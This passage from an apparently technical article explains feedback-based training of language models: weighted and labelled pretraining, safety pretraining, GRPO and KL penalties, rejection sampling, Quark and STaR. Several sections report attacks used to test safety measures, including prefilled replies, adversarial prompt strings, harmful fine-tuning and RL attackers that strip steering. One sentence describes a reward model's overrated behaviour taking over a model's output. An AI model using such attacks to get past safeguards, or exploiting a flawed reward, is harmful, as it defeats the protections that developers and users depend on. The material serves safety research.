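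Even a perfect fit to the toxicity weights could reduce the average toxicity of the corpus's sentences by at most a factor of 2.7. For personal data and Python style, β was 10 and the rewards counted faults per character, so nearly all the weights were close to 1 and the objective was almost the same as plain maximum likelihood.

Nearly equal weights should produce a nearly ordinary model, so they don't explain the loss of general ability. Batch size may partly explain it. In the toxicity experiment, both weighted regressions used batches of 1,024, against 64 for plain pretraining, so the same number of tokens gave a sixteenth as many updates. In the personal-data experiment, the regressions used batches of 64 and came much closer to the plain model on GLUE. However, Korbak and colleagues chose the batch sizes by training loss and did not vary batch size and weighting separately.

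Effective sample size could still matter indirectly. The researchers chose β by comparing scores and KL, and a stronger tilt may have done worse in that comparison because it left too little effective data, though this is conjecture. Their results count against very mild weighting, but they don't show how well reward-weighted likelihood would work with a stronger tilt and a normal batch size.

### Early and late feedback

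Developers usually pretrain on raw text and bring in feedback afterwards. To compare this with using feedback from the start, Korbak and colleagues took models pretrained on raw text for half or 90% of the tokens and trained them further with each of the five objectives, for 1.66 billion or about 300 million tokens respectively. Conditional training from the start did better than any of these. On personal data it scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 for the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 for the shorter. (The paper labels the last figure "3.3B" tokens, but that is the whole training budget and conflicts with the paper's description of the setup.) The model trained with feedback from the start also needed ten rounds of attack on personal data before it did as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

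The models differed in more than timing. The early-feedback model was trained on scored text for all 3.32 billion tokens, twice as many as the longer fine-tuning run and about ten times as many as the shorter one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. Conditional fine-tuning also required adding the two labels to a finished model's vocabulary, which made the model noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, a large part of a 300-million-token run.

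The experiment also doesn't compare corpus tilting with own-sample tilting, because both schedules were offline and used existing text. The researchers report in a footnote that they tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left those runs out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is hard to tune, and a 124-million-parameter model produces few good samples to reinforce, so these results are weak evidence about the method in general. In his thesis, Korbak claims only that early feedback tends to be more effective than feedback used solely in supervised fine-tuning.

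### Rewriting harmful text

Later work moved to larger models and began to change the texts themselves as well as how heavily each was weighted. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) before training models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful passages to add context and explain the harm. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

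They also inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful text. During generation, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half where the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. Every model received safety training after pretraining, and at that point all of them had rates near zero. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to wear away safety training:

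| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering made the models less safe by this measure, although it had worked well in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment. The two experiments measured different things. Removing insults from a corpus makes a model less likely to produce insults unprompted. But when a user makes a harmful request, the model needs to have learned how to respond. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to harmful material fails to learn this.

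Tilting only changes how much each existing text counts, so it can't supply refusals that people never wrote. Rewriting texts with a model can add them, but it also brings in that model's style and errors, and the result is no longer a reweighted sample of human writing.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tags were added in pretraining. The gap may overstate the value of early tags, because the 8% figure corresponds to the full recipe, which also includes the rewritten data, while the comparison model had only standard pretraining.

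### Does earlier always mean safer?

Some of the same researchers later varied when they introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model saw only safe text until the material was added.

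The best starting point depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning, and 20% was best after further training on mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best in all three cases. SafeBeam depends on the model predicting the warning tag accurately, which more practice with the tag should improve. But when the researchers searched for character strings that would make the models comply with harmful requests, the models with a delayed start resisted better under SafeBeam. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

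Models that never saw the interventions were the least safe before instruction tuning, which agrees with the earlier result on filtering. The average score across seven benchmarks of general ability varied little, from 35.6% to 37.2%, and was highest when the interventions started immediately.

A later start also means fewer tokens of safety data, so this experiment too doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Quantity alone can't explain the results with ordinary sampling, because the models trained on the most safety data weren't the safest. Korbak and colleagues found that more and earlier feedback consistently helped, but they didn't test a first phase of clean text followed by a long phase of labelled text, the schedule that did well here.

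### Labels after the text

A model trained on a safe corpus can still learn harmful things if it can combine harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Their rules allowed the statement that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects. They considered an answer harmful if it told someone who asked which drug would cause heart failure in another person.

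When researchers removed every harmful answer from the training data but kept mentions of side effects, attackers could still get harmful answers 30.6% of the time by supplying the beginning of the model's reply, and 43.2% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on harmless data. Rewriting the harmful answers as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of unsafe effects brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

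Their alternative keeps the side effects and adds a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each short stretch of text. An "unsafe" verdict comes with an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop there. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

The position of the label changes what the model learns. In conditional training, the label comes before the text, so the model learns to estimate p(text | label). This makes bad text less likely and lets developers ask for good text. When the label comes after the text, the model learns p(label | text) and can label what it has just written. That label can interrupt bad text once it has started, including text that an attacker has put into the model's reply.

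Li and colleagues repeated the test on real web text, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and verdicts from a small safety classifier. The model recognised 91% of unsafe replies when both its pretraining and fine-tuning data contained verdicts, compared with 80% when only the fine-tuning data did. It also kept this ability longer when attackers fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

This protection relies on the developer keeping control of the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the developer mixed a few of the original training examples into the attacker's data and started every reply with the opening of a verdict. Without these measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave both measures out.

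### From two labels to 844

With two labels, developers have to decide before pretraining what counts as good. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two labels with 844 descriptions of content, so that developers can choose later which way to steer the model. To label the corpus, they ran each stretch of text through an existing model, Gemma 3 4B, and used a sparse autoencoder to pick out recognisable features in its internal activity. They then trained their own 3-billion-parameter model to predict each stretch from the preceding text and a list of features that the stretch did or did not contain.

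The features enter through a separate part of the network that the text cannot change. Ordinary models have no such separation. If f is some property of the text, such as its source or tone, an ordinary model in effect computes

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. Whoever writes the text controls p(f | text), and so a few sentences in a new style can pull the model into that style. When f comes from outside, that factor disappears. The email lists that defeated conditional training are a case where the preceding text overpowered the label, though Castillo and colleagues did not test that attack.

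The researchers steered their model towards concepts and then searched for additions to the prompt that would remove the concept from its replies. Under one automated search, the model kept 92% of its original concept score, while two stronger conventional models that took their instructions from the prompt kept 26% and 19%. Pythia, an older model of similar size that the researchers fine-tuned on steered conversations, is a fairer comparison, and it kept 85%. The gap was much wider against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated 21 of 47 concepts on Pythia and 2 of 37 on the new model. The separate channel also gave stronger and more robust steering in a controlled comparison at about 400 million parameters, with the same data and training recipe. An attacker who can write directly into the network's internal activity can still remove most of the steering.

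The new model scored slightly below Pythia on most benchmarks, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to nearly ten passes over the same data. They repeated the data because labelling takes a lot of compute. With 844 features from a 4-billion-parameter model, labelling even the small repeated dataset took 5–10% of the compute budget, and labelling enough text to train without repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. Korbak and colleagues had expected scoring to take little compute compared with pretraining, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model being trained.

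## How are a model's own samples tilted?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for tilting a model's own samples. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trains its models with it and publishes the objective. One update goes like this:

1. The current model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. A reward function scores each reply.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. The difference is the reply's advantage.
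4. The program changes the model's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. A KL penalty in the same update charges the model for moving away from π₀.

Suppose four replies earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first reply has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Leaving out the KL penalty, the parameters change in proportion to

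0.75 · ∇log π(x₁) − 0.25 · ∇log π(x₂) − 0.25 · ∇log π(x₃) − 0.25 · ∇log π(x₄)

where ∇log π(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of x fastest.

Without the subtraction, the update would still point the right way on average, because the average of r(x) · ∇log π(x) over the model's own texts is the gradient of its average reward. But it would be much noisier. With rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10, it would push all four replies up strongly just because the model happened to write them. The push they share cancels out over many groups, because the probabilities must add up to one. Subtracting the average removes it immediately, so the update is the same as for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Older algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the average, usually one as large as the model itself.

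If all four replies fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *ExTra* (2026) proves this for GRPO and notes that any KL penalty in the loss still pulls the model back towards π₀. A model that succeeds half the time produces a mixed group of four 88% of the time, but at a success rate of 1% or 99%, only 4% of groups are mixed. Developers therefore need tasks of moderate difficulty. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model had to find its way out of a room. Every attempt would have succeeded within the 20 steps allowed in its pretraining games, so the researchers cut the limit to between 4 and 7.

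Versions of GRPO differ in how they scale the advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one success among four replies, this changes the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1.73 and −0.58. With one success among 16, the successful reply's advantage rises from 0.94 to 3.87, so the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves the division out.

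Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes made before it. DeepSeek-V3.2's objective averages over the tokens in each reply, so a token in a 1,000-token reply counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token reply.

Developers usually make several updates from one large batch of replies, and the model changes between them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. It also limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token in a good reply stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling.

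### What the KL penalty does

The penalty for a reply x is β · log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)). In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert explains, developers subtract this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds a KL term to the loss. Subtracting it from the reward makes the penalty's effect easier to follow.

For the same four replies, suppose β = 0.1 and some training has made the successful reply eight times as likely as it was under π₀ and each failed one half as likely. The penalty is 0.21 for the successful reply and −0.07 for each failed one. Subtracting it leaves net rewards of 0.79 for the successful reply and 0.07 for each failed one, and the advantages shrink to 0.54 and −0.18.

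The push weakens as the model moves further away, and it stops when every reply has the same net reward:

r(x) − β · log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)) = constant

Only the tilted model satisfies this equation. In the example, training would stop once the probability of the successful reply, relative to the failed ones, had grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Each further gain in reward requires more KL divergence from π₀ than the last. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention experiments in which the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence, without settling why. The tilting formula gives the same relation if the rewards of π₀'s texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). Training may therefore pass through something like a series of tilted models, though other paths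 could give the same curve.

Early work on language models adjusted β during training. Lambert describes a controller that raised β by up to 2% per step when the measured KL was above a chosen level and lowered it by up to 2% when the KL was below. This fixes the distance from π₀ and lets the temperature vary, so the tilted target keeps changing until the KL settles. Later recipes mostly use a small constant β, such as 0.05, or none.

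### An error in the usual penalty

The penalty in much GRPO code doesn't lead exactly to the tilted model. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the program estimates the KL divergence from the tokens that the model sampled. GRPO's usual estimate for a token is

u − log u − 1, where u = π₀(token)/π_θ(token)

This estimate is never negative, and its average is the correct reverse KL. But training uses the estimate's gradient, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that this gradient is biased.

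Differentiating the estimate gives (1 − u) · ∇log π_θ(token), whereas the gradient of reverse KL needs −log u · ∇log π_θ(token). Averaged over the model's own tokens, the first expression is the gradient of KL(π₀ || π_θ), so the bias swaps the penalty's arguments. For one-token replies and undivided advantages, the optimum that *EMA Policy Gradient* derived for the swapped penalty therefore describes the target of such code better than the exponential tilt does. The difference can be large, as the earlier example with admissions of error showed.

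The biased gradient can also destabilise training. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under π₀ to 0.001, then u is 100, and GRPO's usual penalty pulls the token back with a weight of 99, compared with 4.6 for true reverse KL. DeepSeek-AI corrected the gradient by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled.

### Training without the penalty

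When rewards come from checking answers, as in mathematics and programming, developers often set β to zero. Training then no longer targets the tilted model, and if many answers earn the maximum reward, any mixture of them is optimal.

The starting model still influences which optimum the training moves toward. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a question. A and B are correct, with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and C is wrong. The model has one adjustable number per reply, and training follows the exact gradient of average reward in very small steps until 99% of the model's replies are correct. The table compares the trained model with a tilted model that is equally accurate.

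| Reply | Start | Tilted model, β = 0.2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The tilted model keeps A three times as likely as B. Without the penalty, training makes A 24 times as likely as B, because the model samples A more often and so reinforces it more often. If that training continued indefinitely, B would disappear.

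Even the unpenalised model could have moved further. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.02, compared with 0.86 for the tilted model and 2.02 for an equally accurate model with the shares of A and B swapped. These numbers are only an illustration, because a real network shares its parameters across all replies. But Lambert cites similar evidence from experiments in which reinforcement learning on a new task tended to find solutions close in KL to the original model.

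Researchers have dropped the penalty for various reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) aimed to teach a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. The base model rarely did either, so a penalty for moving away from it would have hindered the training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for advanced science and mathematics problems on two GPUs, which could not hold both the model in training and the frozen copy needed to compute the penalty.

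Training without the penalty can also fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rose during training. But that experiment trained models from scratch, and its penalty measured distance from the model that had produced the latest rollouts, so it supports taking small steps more than staying near a pretrained model. Lambert and colleagues tested the usual kind of penalty on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

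### What laboratories disclose

DeepSeek-V3.2 went through a single reinforcement learning stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences. Fixed rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge model with a separate rubric for each prompt scored the rest. DeepSeek-AI reports that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar joint stage, in which the model interacts with real and simulated environments.

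*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trains one model on that model's own samples to match the specialists by minimizing reverse KL, so the specialists act as teachers and replace the tilted target. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithms and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and environments.

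These are the published details on the KL penalty to a reference model:

| Model or recipe | KL penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Included in the objective | None stated with the formula |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Strength varies by domain; weak or absent for some, such as mathematics | Better performance |
| GLM-5, as reported by Lambert | None | Faster improvement |
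| Kimi K2 to K3, as reported by Lambert | None, and no reference model | None reported |

DeepSeek's account of the V3.2 objective gives no values for β, so outsiders can't work out how strong its tilt was. These laboratories all release their models' weights, and more secretive competitors may do things differently.

Developers who have dropped the penalty often instead limit the gap between the current model and the one that wrote the rollouts. This gap can be large when an agent takes many turns, or when the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In the TMax experiments, training became less stable when the agent took more than ten turns, but not when it took fewer than five. DeepSeek-V3.2's training ignores a low-scoring reply if the model has changed too much since writing it.

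Such limits make each step safer, but they don't determine which distribution the model ends up with. Many small steps can still take it far from π₀, whereas a KL penalty applies to its whole distance from π₀.

### Forward KL from a model's own samples

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, first write down a target distribution and then train a model to match it by forward KL. They can't draw texts from the target, but multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability turns the average they need into one over the model's texts:

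Σ target(x) · ∇log π_θ(x) = Σ π_θ(x) · [target(x)/π_θ(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

The factor in brackets is an importance weight, which corrects for drawing the texts from a distribution other than the target. A text that is ten times as likely under the target as under that distribution counts ten times as much. Khalifa and colleagues draw the texts from a stored copy of the model, so that copy's probability is in the denominator. They replace the copy with the current model whenever the current model is closer to the target.

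This method, the distributional policy gradient, looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with target(x)/π_θ(x) as the reward, but it cannot maximise the average reward, which is 1 over the model's own texts whatever the model does. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, analyse the similarity and use it to borrow a technique from reinforcement learning, subtracting an average from the reward.

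Writing the target down first also lets developers set statistics for the output as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues could require, for example, that half of all generated texts mention a woman. A single text can't meet or break that requirement, so there is no obvious way to reward it. Their method gives texts that mention a woman a weight of exp(λ) and adjusts λ until the share reaches 50%. The result is again a tilted model, but the program finds the reward from the percentage the developer chose.

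The method's weakness is noise. One of Korbak and colleagues' tasks was to make GPT-2, a small early language model, use the word "WikiLeaks" in every text. At first, about one in 100,000 of its texts contained the word. Those texts start with a weight of 100,000 and all others with a weight of zero. About 98% of batches of 2,048 texts would then contain no example, and almost all the rest would contain just one, which would carry all the weight. The weights even out as the model approaches its target.

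Subtracting the average weight helped considerably. On an easier task with the word "amazing", a model trained in batches of 256 used the word in half of its texts after a million samples. Without the subtraction, it never reached half. On six tasks that set a rule for every text, plain reinforcement learning quickly met the rules but lost much of GPT-2's variety. Adding a KL penalty reduced this loss of variety, but training was very unstable. The distributional method kept more of the variety.

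### Reward against variety

Go and colleagues extended the method to other divergences by changing the number that multiplies ∇log π_θ(x). The table shows this number, up to an additive constant, for three of them in the earlier example, where the tilted model is the target and training starts from the pretrained model. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two distributions with their average.

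| Kind of reply | Forward KL: target/model | Reverse KL: log(target/model) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or garbled | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Rude | 0.12 | −2.12 | −0.58 |
| Admission of error | 12.1 | 2.49 | 1.88 |

Forward KL pushes the model very strongly toward rare replies it underproduces. Reverse KL pushes it hardest away from replies it overproduces, and this push grows without limit as a reply's target probability approaches zero.

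One experiment trained GPT-2 to write positive text, using the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and a β of 0.1, so the target distribution multiplies each text's probability by the tenth power of its score. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive text but the least variety, and it didn't bring the model closer to the target as measured by any other divergence. Over a range of tasks, reverse KL generally gave high reward and low variety, while forward KL did the opposite. Jensen–Shannon fell in between and was always among the best compromises. The ordering stayed the same for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

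When the task was to include a particular word, training on forward KL also ended with a higher forward KL than training on any other divergence Go and colleagues tried. They suspect the noisy weights are the cause. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse.

Go and colleagues tested whether the difference in variety arises only because a limited model can't match its target. They used a target that a model of the same design could match exactly, and forward KL still lagged. Reverse KL lost variety early in training but could recover it later. So some of the trade-off between reward and variety comes from the path training takes, and stopping early could make reverse KL seem to reduce variety more than it does.

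### Reward labels on a model's own samples

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, apply the labels of conditional training to text that the model writes itself. Quark repeats these steps:

1. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, and the program scores them and adds them to a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by reward, divides it into five equal parts and gives each part its own label.
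3. The model trains on all five parts by maximum likelihood, with each reply's label in front of it. A penalty of KL(π₀ || π_θ) at each token keeps it near the original model.
4. The model writes new replies with the top label in front, and the cycle starts again.

Developers also use the finished model with the top label. This label always means the best fifth of the current pool, so its standard rises as the pool improves, whereas the threshold in conditional training is fixed. If the model learned the labels perfectly and was trained without a KL penalty, the top label would at first mean the best 20% of the original model's replies. After one round of new samples, it would mean the best 6.7% of those replies.

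Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 Large by having the model write 25 continuations of each of a set of nontoxic prompts. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts with the original model, 4.4% after PPO with a KL penalty and 3.5% after Quark. But the same classifier had supplied the reward during training. People who compared the two methods' continuations judged Quark's less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. By a larger model's estimate, Quark's text stayed closer to ordinary language than PPO's.

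## What lies between a fixed corpus and continual sampling?

Many recipes fall somewhere between training on a fixed corpus and drawing new text for every update. A developer can have a model write some texts, keep the good ones, train on them and stop there, or repeat the whole procedure with the improved model. These recipes differ mainly in who writes the training texts and how often the developer replaces them:

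| Who writes the texts | When new texts replace them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Never | Weighted or labelled pretraining |
| The starting model | Never | One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
| The latest model | Every round | Expert iteration, Quark |
| The current model | At every update | GRPO with one update per batch |

Within a round, the program trains on a fixed set of texts, which are out of date after the first update. Each round is therefore offline training on data that used to be on-policy.

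Training on a fixed corpus and training on a model's own samples can also use the same loss. In *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), each round maximises the average of r(x) · log π_θ(x) over texts from the previous model. Replacing r(x) with exp(r(x)) gives Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression, with a model's output in place of the robot's recorded data.

### What one round aims at

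In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model trains only on its own replies that pass a test. If the replies come from a distribution p and S is the set of replies that pass, an accepted reply x has probability p(x)/p(S), where p(S) is the pass rate.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove in their Lemma 5.1 that this is the closest distribution to p among all those whose texts always pass. For any such distribution q,

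KL(q || p) = KL(q || p(· | S)) − log p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q is the distribution of accepted replies. If every reply from q passes, the KL divergence of q from p is therefore at least −log p(S), which is 0.69 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms) if half of the replies from p pass and 4.6 nats if 1% do. The lemma applies to the training data, which the fitted model will only approximate.

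If the reward is a graded score, developers can use best-of-n selection, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the model's replies that score lower than a given reply. For random replies, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a reply to win, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives a KL from the original model of

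ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Its derivation assumes that no two replies tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. When replies tie, the true KL can be far lower. For example, if half of the replies pass a yes-or-no test, the best of 16 almost always passes, but the KL is only 0.69 nats.

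Unlike an exponential tilt, best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as before. With n = 16, a behaviour with a base probability of one in a million stays below 16 in a million, however much the reward model overrates it.

### What happens when the rounds repeat

Repeating an exact accept-or-reject step changes nothing, because every reply from the new model already passes the test. Soft tilts do add up. If each round multiplies the current distribution by exp(r(x)/β) and the model fits the result perfectly, then after k rounds

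π_k(x) = π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β) / Z_k

Tilting k times at temperature β is the same as tilting once at temperature β/k. In the example of the curt and polite replies, four rounds with β = 1 raise the polite reply from 10% to 86%. The effect of best-of-n accumulates even faster, because k exact rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of nᵏ samples. After five rounds of best-of-16, the overrated one-in-a-million behaviour would make up about 65% of the output if it had the highest score.

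Some methods return to the original parameters before each round of training, but this doesn't undo the earlier tilts because the new training texts still come from the latest model. A KL penalty towards a fixed π₀ does prevent the tilts from building up.

An exact accept-or-reject step needs only one round, but developers run several because real training fits the accepted replies only partly. Also, a prompt without any accepted replies adds nothing to the data, but training on other prompts may make it solvable in the next round. The formulas leave out this transfer because they treat each prompt separately.

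Shenfeld and colleagues use their lemma to explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. When correct replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, a policy-gradient update moves the model a small step towards its own correct replies. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly keeping the correct replies and refitting the model to them leads to the always-correct model closest to π₀. One condition concerns the geometry of the set of possible models, and they note that neural networks generally don't satisfy it. Another is that the fitting errors over all rounds have a finite sum.

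Small gradient steps can break the second condition. In the earlier example with two correct replies, A started three times as likely as B. One exact round of rejection sampling keeps that ratio, but small unpenalised steps raised it to 24. Refitting fully to the accepted replies can therefore preserve more variety than following the gradient of the same reward.

### Easy prompts crowd the data

If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 16 attempts produce at least one correct reply with a probability of only 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The table shows how this skews a dataset with equal numbers of prompts at four levels of difficulty:

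| Success rate | Chance of any accepted reply in 16 | Share of data, keeping all accepted replies | Share of data, keeping one per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 81% | 7% | 27% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 33% | 34% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 60% | 34% |

The easiest prompts supply 90 times as many accepted replies as the hardest, but the difference in their effect on the success rate is smaller because the model has less left to learn from the easiest prompts. At the start of training, an accepted reply raises the log-odds of success in proportion to the failure rate, which is 0.1 for the easiest prompts and 0.99 for the hardest. The total effect on the log-odds is therefore about nine times as large for the easiest prompts. The rest of what the model learns from the easiest prompts is which of many correct replies to favour.

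The simplest correction is to cap the number of correct samples kept per prompt. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and kept at most ten correct ones. This cap reduces the imbalance between problems with success rates of 90% and 1% from 90 to 1 to about 31 to 1. Another correction is to spend more attempts on hard prompts. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 299 attempts when the success rate is 1% and five when it is 50%. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts the number of attempts during training and reports that this also improves PPO and GRPO.

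*ReST-RL* (2025) instead changes where the model starts sampling. It selects beginnings of earlier solutions by reward, has the model write new endings, and trains on those with GRPO. Suppose a solution has two halves that each succeed 10% of the time. A full attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but an attempt that starts from a good first half succeeds 10% of the time, so 16 such attempts have an 81% chance of at least one success. This training did better than ordinary GRPO on several coding benchmarks.

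### Expert iteration

A developer can also improve on the model's first attempts by searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly. The expert is a slow tree search that plays out thousands of possible continuations before each move, guided by the apprentice. In each round:

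1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for a good move in each position.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert's search.

The method depends on a gap in strength between the expert and the apprentice. On a 9×9 board, a search guided by an apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. Later apprentices, which don't search, comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds.

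Anthony and colleagues trained one apprentice network on the moves the search chose and another on how often the search had explored each move. Both networks predicted the search's chosen moves about equally well, but the second was 50 rating points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of the games between them. Its mistakes were less serious because its training penalised confusing two similarly good moves less than choosing a bad one.

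Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level than a standard policy-gradient method that started from the same network. The final search program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, when both used 10,000 search iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used an independently developed version of the method and about 100,000 times as much training computation.

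Tree search can find a winning move that the apprentice would almost never choose, because it explores what happens after the move. Best-of-n has no lookahead and can only choose among complete attempts sampled from the model. For language models, sampling followed by a test often replaces tree search, but it is a weaker expert.

### STaR and the problem of unsolved questions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. They gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model.

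The model stops improving in this loop once it can't solve any new questions. For the questions it failed, the researchers therefore put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on this reasoning with the hint removed, as if it had found the solution alone.

Keeping only the reasoning that ends in the right answer amounts to sampling from p(reasoning | question, correct answer). Giving the model the answer can approximate this distribution directly, without waiting for an attempt to succeed. But the model may also write a poor justification for an answer it already has, and a test of the final answer won't catch that. When Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with correct answers and wrong reasoning.

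These are Zelikman and colleagues' results on a multiple-choice test of common sense and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| GPT-J | Common sense | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Given worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Hints helped most in addition, where one round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32%. In school mathematics, they added usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions, so the small gain there isn't surprising.

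The test used to select samples matters as much as the loop. On a question with five choices, a model can guess the right answer about 20% of the time whatever its reasoning. Sampling more varied reasoning produced more correct answers with bad reasoning and made the models worse. The starting model also needs some ability, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition.

### ReST and ReST-EM

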